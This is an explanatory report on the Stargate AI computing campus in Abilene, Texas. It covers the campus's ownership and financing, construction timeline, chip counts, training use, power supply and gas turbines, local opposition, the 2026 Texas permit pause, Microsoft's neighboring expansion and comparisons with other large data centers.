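# Lancium, the Abilene campus and the buildout of frontier AI computing

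## The Abilene campus: who owns it, who built it and what it runs

The Abilene campus consists of eight data center buildings outside Abilene, in west-central Texas, where OpenAI develops AI models. It is the first site of Stargate, a program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners to build large-scale AI computing in the United States. Lancium, a Texas developer of sites for large electricity users, owns the land and the electrical infrastructure. Crusoe, a data center company, built and operates the buildings with two financial partners. Oracle leases the buildings and owns the Nvidia chips inside them.

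### Units of power and computing

Descriptions of the campus use two measures of power, one almost 50% larger than the other. The larger, facility power, is all the electricity a data center can draw, including for cooling and lighting. For the eight buildings it comes to about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. IT power is the part that reaches the computers. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile that the research institute Epoch AI updates as construction proceeds, puts it at 824 megawatts (MW). Crusoe has reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which gives the same total. Facility power is the most a site can draw, not what it uses on an ordinary day, so the 376 MW difference is not simply the power used for cooling.

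Because chips of different generations differ so much in speed, Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, when it does arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that works well for AI. That is about 2 quadrillion operations per second. Epoch AI estimates the finished campus's peak capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, but real jobs run slower than that.

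The machines do both training, which produces or improves a model, and inference, which runs a finished model for its users. The same chips can do either.

### Lancium's route from bitcoin to AI

Lancium started in 2017 with a plan to use electricity that few others wanted. Wind farms in West Texas often produce more power than the transmission lines can carry to the cities, and on a windy night the local wholesale price can fall to zero or below. Bitcoin mining suits this market because the machines, which compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward, need little besides power and an internet connection and lose only working time when they are switched off. Lancium developed software to turn them up and down quickly in response to prices and instructions from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid. A flexible user like this can buy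 power when it is cheap, and the grid operator pays it for standing ready to cut its use when power is short.

Doing this on a large scale requires big tracts of land near high-voltage lines. It also requires interconnection, the approved physical link between a large electricity user and the grid. Both turned out to be worth more to AI companies than to bitcoin miners. Epoch AI dates the first substation at Abilene, rated at 200 MW, to 2022, two years before anyone cleared ground for the present buildings. When AI developers sought hundreds of megawatts at short notice, Lancium had a site where part of the slow preparation was already done. Its business is now mainly securing land and grid connections, installing the electrical infrastructure, and bringing in other companies to build and fill the data centers.

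The flexibility that made the original idea profitable is harder to achieve at the Abilene campus. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $31.2 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. An owner of equipment that expensive has a strong reason to keep it running even when electricity prices are high.

### The chain of control and the money behind it

Crusoe has a similar past. It began by running bitcoin machines on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off at the well. At Abilene it is in a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which invests in data centers. The partners arranged $3.4 billion in October 2024 for the first two buildings and another $11.6 billion in May 2025 for the other six, $15 billion in all.

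Most of the $15 billion is borrowed. TechSpot reported that JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans, including one tranche of $7.1 billion. If all of it counts toward the $15 billion, about $5.4 billion came from equity and other lenders. Lancium has separately borrowed $600 million, which is small next to the other sums, as one would expect of a company that pays for land and electrical equipment but not for chips.

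The chips are the largest expense, and Oracle pays for them. TechSpot put Oracle's order for 400,000 Nvidia chips at about $40 billion. Adding $15 billion for the buildings brings the total to $55 billion, well above Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion. Neither figure is an audited cost, and the order price comes from press reports published before most of the chips had arrived. The public figures support only a range of roughly $30 billion to $55 billion.

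Oracle's ability to pay has also drawn press attention. On 20 November 2026 Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needs for its contract with OpenAI, including financing from its vendors, and rejected in advance any media reports to the contrary. It also said it does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. Until then, Oracle relies on outside money to build capacity for OpenAI, whose payments are supposed to cover the cost later.

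Each company therefore controls something different. Lancium controls the land and the power connection, and Crusoe keeps the buildings running. Oracle chooses the hardware and operates the cloud service that runs on it, and OpenAI, as Oracle's customer, decides which jobs the machines do. The companies' own descriptions blur these roles. Oracle, a tenant, writes of "our Abilene campus", and OpenAI, the tenant's customer, calls it "our flagship Stargate site".

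In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. When OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could supply, the companies arranged for it to use Oracle's capacity through Microsoft's cloud platform, an arrangement that included Abilene. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI announced Stargate at the same time. OpenAI then contracted directly with Oracle, and Abilene, which had already been under construction for more than half a year, became the first Stargate site.

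OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. This figure measures capacity secured, not capacity already running. In the same month, the flagship site had two working buildings, with a combined 206 MW of IT power.

### The construction record

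Land clearing for the first two buildings began at the end of May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks of GB200, Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, in June 2025. A fact sheet dated 23 September 2025 described the campus as already "up and running" on Oracle's cloud (Oracle, 2025), which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Building 1 was fully working by 26 September. Building 2 still had construction equipment around it at that point.

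Oracle claims in *Abilene, Texas Data Center* (2026) that AI workloads went live less than a year after construction began, which makes the pace sound slightly better than it was. The first racks arrived about thirteen months after land clearing, and a full building took sixteen, so the claim can be true only if construction is counted from some time after land clearing. Sixteen months is still fast for a building that draws as much power as a small city.

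| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents (all estimated) | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Estimate from satellite images and a Crusoe announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Estimate from a state building filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Estimate from satellite images and an Oracle post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Disclosed on Oracle's earnings call |
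| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Estimate; not confirmed |

Oracle's statements support several of these rows. In March 2026, after reports that a planned expansion had collapsed, Oracle said that two buildings were "completely operational", Capacity reported. Oracle repeated this on 22 April and gave the working capacity as 200 MW. The firmest figure comes from 10 September, when Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, and that these made up 618 MW, or 75% of the total. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle supplies the chips.

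It is less certain whether Buildings 7 and 8 are operating. In late March 2026, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would also start operating seven months after that stage, in early November. But the seven months assume that Building 3 started in April, and Epoch AI's own timeline now puts that in late May, which would move Building 8's start to about 18 November. Two days after that date, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete", which a company would not normally say of a finished one. Oracle has disclosed 618 MW of capacity. The 824 MW figure is an estimate that was probably a few weeks early and may since have become correct.

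### Counting the chips

Published counts of the chips at Abilene range from 64,000 to 450,000, mostly because they refer to different dates and use different units.

Epoch AI uses a figure of about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, per building. Dividing 103 MW by 50,000 gives roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for the other processors and the network. Dividing 127,000 H100-equivalents by 50,000 gives about 2.5 H100-equivalents for each of the newer chips. At 50,000 GPUs each, eight buildings would hold 400,000, the same number as in Oracle's order.

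The figure of 450,000 also describes the full campus. At 824 MW, that is about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU rather than 2, and a modest difference in how much network and storage equipment is counted would explain the gap. The figure of 64,000 is older and covers less than the full campus. Press reports in March 2025 said Oracle and OpenAI planned to install that many GB200 chips by the end of 2026. A GB200 unit joins two GPUs to one general-purpose processor, but people use the name both for the unit and for a single GPU, so the figure could mean either 64,000 or 128,000 GPUs, and the campus has passed both numbers.

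Published figures for raw speed vary even more. In October 2025 Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, the cluster design that underlies the Abilene supercomputer, with a peak of 16 zettaFLOPS, or 16 sextillion operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate for all eight buildings is 2 sextillion. Oracle's figure should not be read as Abilene's speed, because it is the upper limit for clusters that span multiple data centers and because chip vendors usually quote peaks in lower-precision arithmetic than 8-bit.

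### The models trained on the site

OpenAI wrote on 29 April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5, its leading model that spring, at Abilene on GB200 systems in Oracle's cloud. Only Buildings 1 and 2 were running by then, so the training could have used at most about 100,000 GPUs.

How much of GPT-5.5's training took place at Abilene is disputed. In pretraining, which takes months, a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and software rewards good attempts. According to a secondhand account in Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis maintains that GPT-5.5 went through only post-training on the 100,000-GPU GB200 cluster, and that OpenAI had pretrained the base model on Hopper chips, the generation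 that includes the H100. Epoch AI lists only the newer Blackwell generation at Abilene, so if Patel is right, the pretraining happened elsewhere.

The timing gives Patel some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that the company was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" what he expected to be the world's best model. *GPT 6*, a log of remarks about OpenAI's coming models, took him to mean GPT-6, but GPT-5.5, which came out the following month, fits at least as well. A model that close to release would have been in post-training. This doesn't prove Patel's point, and OpenAI's wording fits either account because "trained" can refer to any of the stages.

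The evidence that pretraining took place in Texas is much better for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 and described it as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the briefing before the launch, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said that the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs at the site for pretraining, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Clark also said that, judging by the tests OpenAI runs during pretraining, Astra's gain in capability over the preceding model was larger than that model's gain over its own predecessor, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI's account agrees with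 that of its supplier, Oracle, which said in a statement of 20 November that Astra was trained in Abilene.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" in a post on X. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes the post but takes the number to mean server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and need about 15 GW, roughly eighteen times the IT power of the whole campus. The number must refer to GPUs, which fill about 1,400 racks, or two buildings.

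By Epoch AI's estimate in May, a run of that size would have used nearly all of the Abilene site before Buildings 3 and 4 opened and about half of it afterwards. It would use a quarter of the site with all eight buildings operating. Huang also wrote of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. That equals the capacity of the full campus, although PC Gamer's account does not link the plan to Abilene.

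The use of the remaining machines is much less clear. OpenAI reported in the summer of 2025 that it had begun "early training and inference workloads" on the first racks, so the site has served both purposes from the start, but the company has not published the split between them. NVIDIA has said that GPT-5.5 runs for its users on GB200 systems, the type installed at Abilene, but not where those systems are. Training and inference are also hard to separate because a model undergoing reinforcement learning in post-training spends much of its time generating answers, which is the same computation as inference. OpenAI can also switch GPUs between the two uses as demand changes, without any change to the buildings that a satellite could detect.

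## How the campus gets its electricity, and whether power limits AI

Two substations link the Abilene campus to the Texas grid. Together they can deliver about 1.2 GW, which matches the facility power of the eight buildings. The site also has a gas-fired power plant of about 360 MW, though accounts differ on whether it is a backup or a regular source of power.

### The grid connection

A substation lowers the high voltage of a transmission line to a level that buildings can use. The campus has two, both built by the contractor Mortenson, whose *Abilene Data Center Development* gives their sizes and dates. Work on the smaller one began in May 2022. It takes power from a 138-kilovolt line and was designed for 200 MW, and Mortenson enlarged it in late 2024. The larger one covers 12.5 acres and handles 1 GW at 345 kilovolts. At the same current, the newer connection carries two and a half times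 as much power, because power is proportional to voltage.

Construction of the larger substation began in spring 2025. Its first transformer came on in December, and the full gigawatt was available on 10 March 2026. Mortenson could not get all the permanent transformers in time, so it installed temporary units in three of the five main positions and planned to replace them by October.

Epoch AI considers the 200 MW substation sufficient for Buildings 1 and 2, but it would have had little or no spare capacity. The two buildings have 206 MW of IT power, and their share of the campus's facility power, about a quarter, is roughly 300 MW. Perhaps the 2024 enlargement raised the substation's limit, or the buildings ran below their maximum. Building 2 may also have depended on the new substation, whose first transformer started operating five days before Epoch AI's date for that building. The construction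 magazine ENR reported that power was a major concern for the builders even with a 200 MW substation nearby.

By March 2026 the situation had reversed. The campus had its full grid capacity, but only two buildings were running. Epoch AI estimates that the next two did not start until late May, and the size of the grid connection did not cause that ten-week delay.

West Texas wind power reaches the campus through the same lines. Surplus wind power was one of Abilene's attractions, but the grid mixes the output of all its power plants. Even if a buyer contracts to pay a wind farm for every megawatt-hour the buyer uses, its computers will run largely on gas on a windless evening.

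### The gas plant: backup or regular supply

The plant has ten turbines with a combined capacity of 360.5 MW. Crusoe told the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight that it will use them only for backup, but Texas regulators have cleared them for continuous use, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. The permits allow the turbines and 62 diesel generators to emit a combined total of more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Turbines of this type emit roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so they would have to run nearly all year to produce that much. Floodlight notes that actual emissions are usually below the permitted maximum.

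There is little evidence that the turbines run regularly. Floodlight's thermal camera showed one of the ten running in late March 2026, which may have been a test. Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects, describes a plan to move the turbines to backup once the grid connection was live, which implies regular use before then. But the developers had little time to run them that way. Epoch AI saw only five turbines in place in September 2025, and the plant first looked complete in an image taken two weeks after the larger substation reached full capacity. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the plant as operating but doesn't show how often it runs. Crusoe's description is probably right for the plant as it stands, although the company could switch to regular use without a new permit.

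The plans for more turbines are harder to interpret as backup. Crusoe applied for a second permit, covering 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes this as additional equipment "for onsite consumption in data center buildings" and does not mention backup. Cleanview puts the turbine orders at about 1,180 MW, nearly the facility power of all eight buildings. That would be enough to run the campus without the grid, but a complete backup would require the same capacity.

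### Cooling without evaporation

Many data centers shed heat by evaporating water. At Abilene, sealed pipes carry the same water back and forth between the computers and outdoor chillers. OpenAI says the initial fill takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building. It expects the whole cooling system, once complete, to use about as much water a year as four average households.

The cooling system saves water but uses more electricity, because chillers and fans have to remove heat that evaporation would otherwise remove. Cooling can use at most 376 MW, the difference between facility power and IT power. OpenAI's water figure covers only the cooling system, not any water used by the power stations that supply the grid.

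### The price of power and the price of delay

If the eight buildings drew 1.2 GW all year, they would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours of electricity. Actual consumption is lower, because 1.2 GW is their maximum power. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, 10.5 terawatt-hours would cost about $525 million. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion, or about $6.2 billion a year over five years. Electricity would then be about 8% of the combined annual cost, and doubling its price would raise that total by about 8%.

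Delay is much more expensive. Leaving all the installed equipment idle for one month would waste about $520 million of that capital cost, as much as a year of electricity costs. A developer can therefore justify paying for temporary transformers, or for turbines whose power costs more than the grid's, if they let the campus start even a few weeks earlier.

So the claim that power limits AI is mostly about how soon power is available. Abilene only partly supports it, because the campus's grid capacity was ready before most of the computers. Other developers have taken more risk. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that two Texas campuses, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic, were well into construction with air permits for less than half of the on-site power they need.

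### Whether supply can keep pace

The highest figures for future demand come from ERCOT's interconnection queue, which in August 2026 held requests for 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, over five times the grid's record peak (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Governor Greg Abbott said data centers made up about 90% of the queue. Joining the queue commits a developer to much less than building does, and few people expect most of these projects to go ahead. ERCOT's officials thought that up to 200 GW could qualify for Batch Zero, the first group of projects that it planned to assess together. They considered 65 GW the most likely amount to be built by 2032 (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Even 65 GW would add at least two-thirds to the record peak.

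Individual training runs are growing too. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining needed about a quarter of the finished campus, and a run on the 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned would need all of it. A run four times that size would need nearly 5 GW of facility power.

On-site gas is the quickest way to power a data center in Texas, partly because regulators approve it quickly. Inside Climate News reported that a developer applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. The state granted the permit on 14 January. According to the environmental lawyers' group ACOEL, Texas has no general siting law for power plants, so the air permit is in practice the main state approval such a project needs.

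Thomas counts 24 GW of permitted on-site gas capacity in Texas, but only about 3 GW of it is operating or under construction. The rest is waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that power limits AI, in which AI companies would immediately use any power they were allowed to generate. The large totals for planned gas plants are also a poor guide to what will be running in two or three years.

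A solar farm in Texas produces, on average, roughly a quarter of its rated capacity, so a steady supply of 1.2 GW would take about 5 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. Using solar to save gas during the day is easier than using it to replace the gas turbines.

Flexible demand could in principle reduce the need for new power plants. A grid needs enough capacity to meet its highest peak, so it has capacity to spare for most of the year. A large user can connect without adding to that peak if it cuts back during the few hours when supply is tightest. Lancium's software turned bitcoin machines down at such times. An AI operator could do something similar by saving and pausing a training run, or by sending users' requests to another site.

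In the cost example, an idle hour at Abilene wastes about $710,000 of capital cost, or nearly $600 for each megawatt-hour not used. Wholesale electricity prices in Texas go that high only in rare hours of shortage, so the savings would seldom justify a pause. Agreeing to pause might be worthwhile if it got the operator a grid connection sooner, given the cost of delay.

If the gas turbines took over during a shortage, the campus could cut its draw from the grid by up to 360 MW, or 30% of facility power, without stopping any computers. Crusoe described the turbines as backup, which is compatible with this use, but did not say that it runs them at ERCOT's request. OpenAI's April 2026 account of the site covers water in detail but does not mention flexible demand. Lancium's method is a plausible option for an AI campus, but its record with bitcoin machines is weak evidence that the Abilene buildings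 use it.

### Local effects in Abilene

Data centers also need nearby residents to accept, or at least tolerate, them. Abilene residents heard promises that the industry would transform the city's economy. By August 2026 the city had a housing crisis, and some residents were wondering when the benefits would come, according to Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*.

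Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the gas plant, told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction had begun. She tried to sell her house but got no offers. Realtors suggested that she rent it to construction workers instead, but she cannot afford a second home. Her neighbor Paul Daniel, 81, said the campus "just kind of ruined our area."

Crusoe says it takes such concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements. Officials also say data centers boost local economies, and OpenAI has written that its projects should bring good jobs and new local revenue. Neither company gave amounts for Abilene in those statements. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) appeared alongside a report that Texas cities and counties were giving up $1 billion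 in local taxes to data centers in return for minimal job guarantees.

The permits added to the resentment. Crusoe got its first ten turbines approved under minor permits, a category meant for small polluters that requires no public notice or environmental study. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that the developers should have included all the turbines in one application and that splitting them could violate federal policy. The Texas commission replied that it issues only permits that comply with its rules, including rules on public participation.

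### The Texas halt of 2026

Similar complaints across the state turned Abbott into a critic of the industry, though he had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development the year before. On 3 August 2026 he ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to stop approving grid connections for data centers until they had audited the projects in the queue. Developers had to report their power and water use, tax breaks and ownership. ERCOT had planned to announce that week which projects qualified for Batch Zero, but it postponed the process, Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

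The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, less than one idle month would cost at a fully equipped campus like Abilene. Most projects in a queue have yet to buy their chips, which would help explain the difference.

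About 300 large data centers faced delays under the order, but it did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The Abilene buildings already had their grid connection. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranked the campus first among data centers under construction in the state and predicted that the pause would have little effect on that work. Developers planning to generate all their own power did not need ERCOT's approval.

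Abbott partly closed that gap on 21 September, when he told the environmental commission to issue no permits for data center projects until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). In October, campaigners found that some construction permits were still going through despite the order, and the commission then shut down its automated filing system.

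On 3 November Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and the commission resumed reviewing permits. By Thomas's count, it approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants within days.

One of those permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, near Brownsville. It allows 35 mobile gas turbines with a capacity of about 750 MW, and eight permanent turbines to replace them later. Thomas writes that satellite images show SpaceX began installing the mobile turbines before it had the permit. The company also plans about 4.3 GW of fuel cells there, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026).

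Abbott tied new grid connections to the end of the audit. ERCOT has answers from 93% of the 465 projects it surveyed on community impacts. It will report its full findings on 10 December, and the utility regulator will discuss them a week later. The wait means that, for now, a developer with its own gas plant can move sooner than one waiting for a grid connection. Thomas expects the state to approve another 6 to 10 GW of on-site gas before Abbott leaves office on 19 January 2027. If Crusoe's application for 41 more turbines is still undecided by then, it would presumably fall under Hinojosa's pause.

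## The expansion that went to Microsoft, and how Abilene compares with other sites

OpenAI and Oracle planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of facility power, then dropped the plan in early March 2026. Three weeks later Microsoft took the extra 900 MW, on land next to the buildings that OpenAI uses.

### Why the expansion fell through

Land clearing for the new buildings began in November 2025, although Oracle and OpenAI never finalized a lease for them. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), which broke the news on 6 March, reported that negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed the decision without explaining it, writing that the company had considered expanding but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

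The Information called power the "real reason" OpenAI did not take the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The new buildings would have waited roughly a year for electricity, and by then Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware argues that it made no commercial sense for OpenAI to commit to 600 MW of Blackwell chips that would be out of date before the buildings opened. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* also reports that OpenAI preferred to buy Rubin chips for a different data center.

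Newer chips are a weaker explanation for the expansion going to Microsoft than they seem, because a building that opens in 2027 can hold the chips of 2027, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Rubin at this site. A year's wait for power would favor other locations only if they were ready sooner, and few were. Epoch AI expects the first building at OpenAI's next site, in neighboring Shackelford County, to start in August 2027, only a month before Microsoft's first. A site in Milam County, Texas, looked quicker, since its developer was due to finish the first building by October 2026.

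Financing better explains why one tenant left and another came. Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle was carrying more than $100 billion in debt for its Stargate commitments. Microsoft can pay for far more of its construction out of earnings. This is an inference, because the companies have not published the terms they discussed.

Tom's Hardware also mentions a winter storm that disrupted the liquid cooling and took "several buildings" offline for days. Only two buildings were running that winter, so the account is either exaggerated or includes buildings that Crusoe was still preparing. The outage is a weak reason for leaving, because OpenAI kept its claim on all eight buildings.

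Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" on 9 March. It said it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that it had completed the leasing for its national agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW. The next day it denied any delay to the planned capacity at Abilene. These statements can all be true even though the expansion fell through, because Oracle was describing the eight existing buildings and the national agreement, not the expansion lease. Shareholders had sued Oracle over its disclosures about the buildout, which may be why it responded so forcefully.

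Crusoe meanwhile needed a tenant. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia wanted to keep out chips from its competitor AMD, so it paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta about leasing it. Meta did not take the site.

### What Microsoft is building

The new campus will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, according to the developer's announcement of 27 March (Crusoe, 2026). Each will use more than three times as much as an existing building. The Decoder wrote that Oracle had wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings. Six of the existing size would use 618 MW of IT power, so the 600 MW in press reports and the 900 MW in Crusoe's announcement probably describe much the same expansion, with the lower figure counting IT power and the higher one facility power.

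Crusoe is also building a 900 MW power plant with batteries on the site. Its capacity matches the campus's entire facility power, so Microsoft's buildings could in principle run without the grid. The older plant next door is too small to do the same for the Stargate buildings. Crusoe expects to power up the first new building in mid-2027.

The move makes Microsoft and OpenAI neighbors in Abilene. Microsoft still owns about 27% of OpenAI, but the two companies increasingly develop AI separately, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). In its statement, Microsoft gave no particular reason for choosing Abilene beyond growing customer demand.

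Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the Microsoft site will have 1,481,000 H100-equivalents on 672 MW of IT power in late 2027. That is about 2,200 per megawatt, or about 1.8 times the roughly 1,240 at the neighboring Stargate buildings. The Microsoft site would also have more computing in total, with two buildings instead of eight.

Epoch AI's cost estimates work out at $17,000 per H100-equivalent for Microsoft's site and $31,000 for Stargate's. Per megawatt, they come to about $38 million at both sites and at nearly every other large site in its directory. Microsoft's lower cost per unit of computing therefore follows from the assumption that a megawatt filled with Rubin chips costs the same as one filled with Blackwell, and is not evidence that Microsoft will pay much less.

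### The largest sites compared

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates. The figures show current capacity for sites already running and projected total capacity at completion for sites under construction. The owner is the company that owns the chips.

| Site | Owner | User | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Grid, with on-site gas | Running; last two buildings unconfirmed |
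| Microsoft's Abilene site | Microsoft | Microsoft (likely) | 672 MW | 1,481,000 | On-site plant | Projected for late 2027 |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 | On-site gas | Projected for late 2028 |
| Stargate Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | On-site fuel cells | Projected for late 2028 |
| Stargate Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | 988 MW | 2,880,000 | Grid | Projected for late 2028 |
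| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | On-site gas and batteries | Running, still growing |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Not listed | Running, still growing |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | On-site gas, at least in part | Running, still growing |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) | 369 MW | 446,000 | Grid | Running; 2,263 MW projected for 2028 |

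Abilene ranks third in IT power but second in computing capacity. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* attributes New Carlisle's capacity to Trainium2, a chip Amazon designed. Nearly 500,000 of these chips were running there in October 2025, equivalent to only 300,000 H100s.

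These rankings are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2, at 946 MW, second. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and put it first. Epoch says about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By that margin, New Carlisle could have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Abilene's figure is more certain than most because Oracle disclosed three-quarters of it.

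Part of Meta's Prometheus site consists of weatherproof tents full of servers. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a drone with an infrared camera filmed six of them next to a 200 MW gas plant in August 2026. Four of the six had warm roof vents, which is consistent with the plant running at about 69% of its turbine capacity. The 676 MW in the table is less certain because it depends on Meta's gas plants having reached full operation by 30 November, as planning documents had predicted.

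On-site generation is now common at this scale. Colossus 2 runs on its own gas turbines and batteries, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests it may have done so to get permission sooner. Colossus 2's first cluster started less than eight months after land clearing began, half the time Abilene's first building took, though SpaceXAI used an existing building.

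OpenAI's later sites vary more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a planned ten-building campus in Shackelford County, 20 km from the original one. The New Mexico developer first planned gas-fired microgrids, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* now lists up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity without combustion. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* ties the site's completion date to DTE's schedule. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus also depends on the grid. If Microsoft finishes it as planned, it would become the largest site Epoch AI tracks, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

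Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the program's planned facility power at more than 9 GW, including three more sites in Milam County, Wisconsin and Ohio. In August 2026 OpenAI also agreed to lease a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is building the Milam County site. It would be larger than all seven earlier sites together. Such totals should be treated cautiously, because OpenAI withdrew from the Abilene expansion after site work had begun. Local politics can also interfere with planned sites. Lordstown, the Ohio town with a Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and residents oppose the Michigan project.

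Cottier (2026) calculated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would rise from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to more than 17 million by the end of 2028. The New Mexico campus, the largest project in the table by computing capacity, would have 5.1 million. The trend will therefore slow unless someone builds a much larger site soon.

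### Who holds the land, the chips and the computing time

Land and grid connections are the least concentrated part of the business. Five developers are building the seven Stargate sites, counting SoftBank's ventures as one. Lancium has 4 GW of leased capacity and a development pipeline of more than 15 GW, according to BIC Magazine's *NVIDIA and Lancium team up to power 15 GW of AI factories*. The leased capacity is a much better guide to what Lancium will build than the pipeline.

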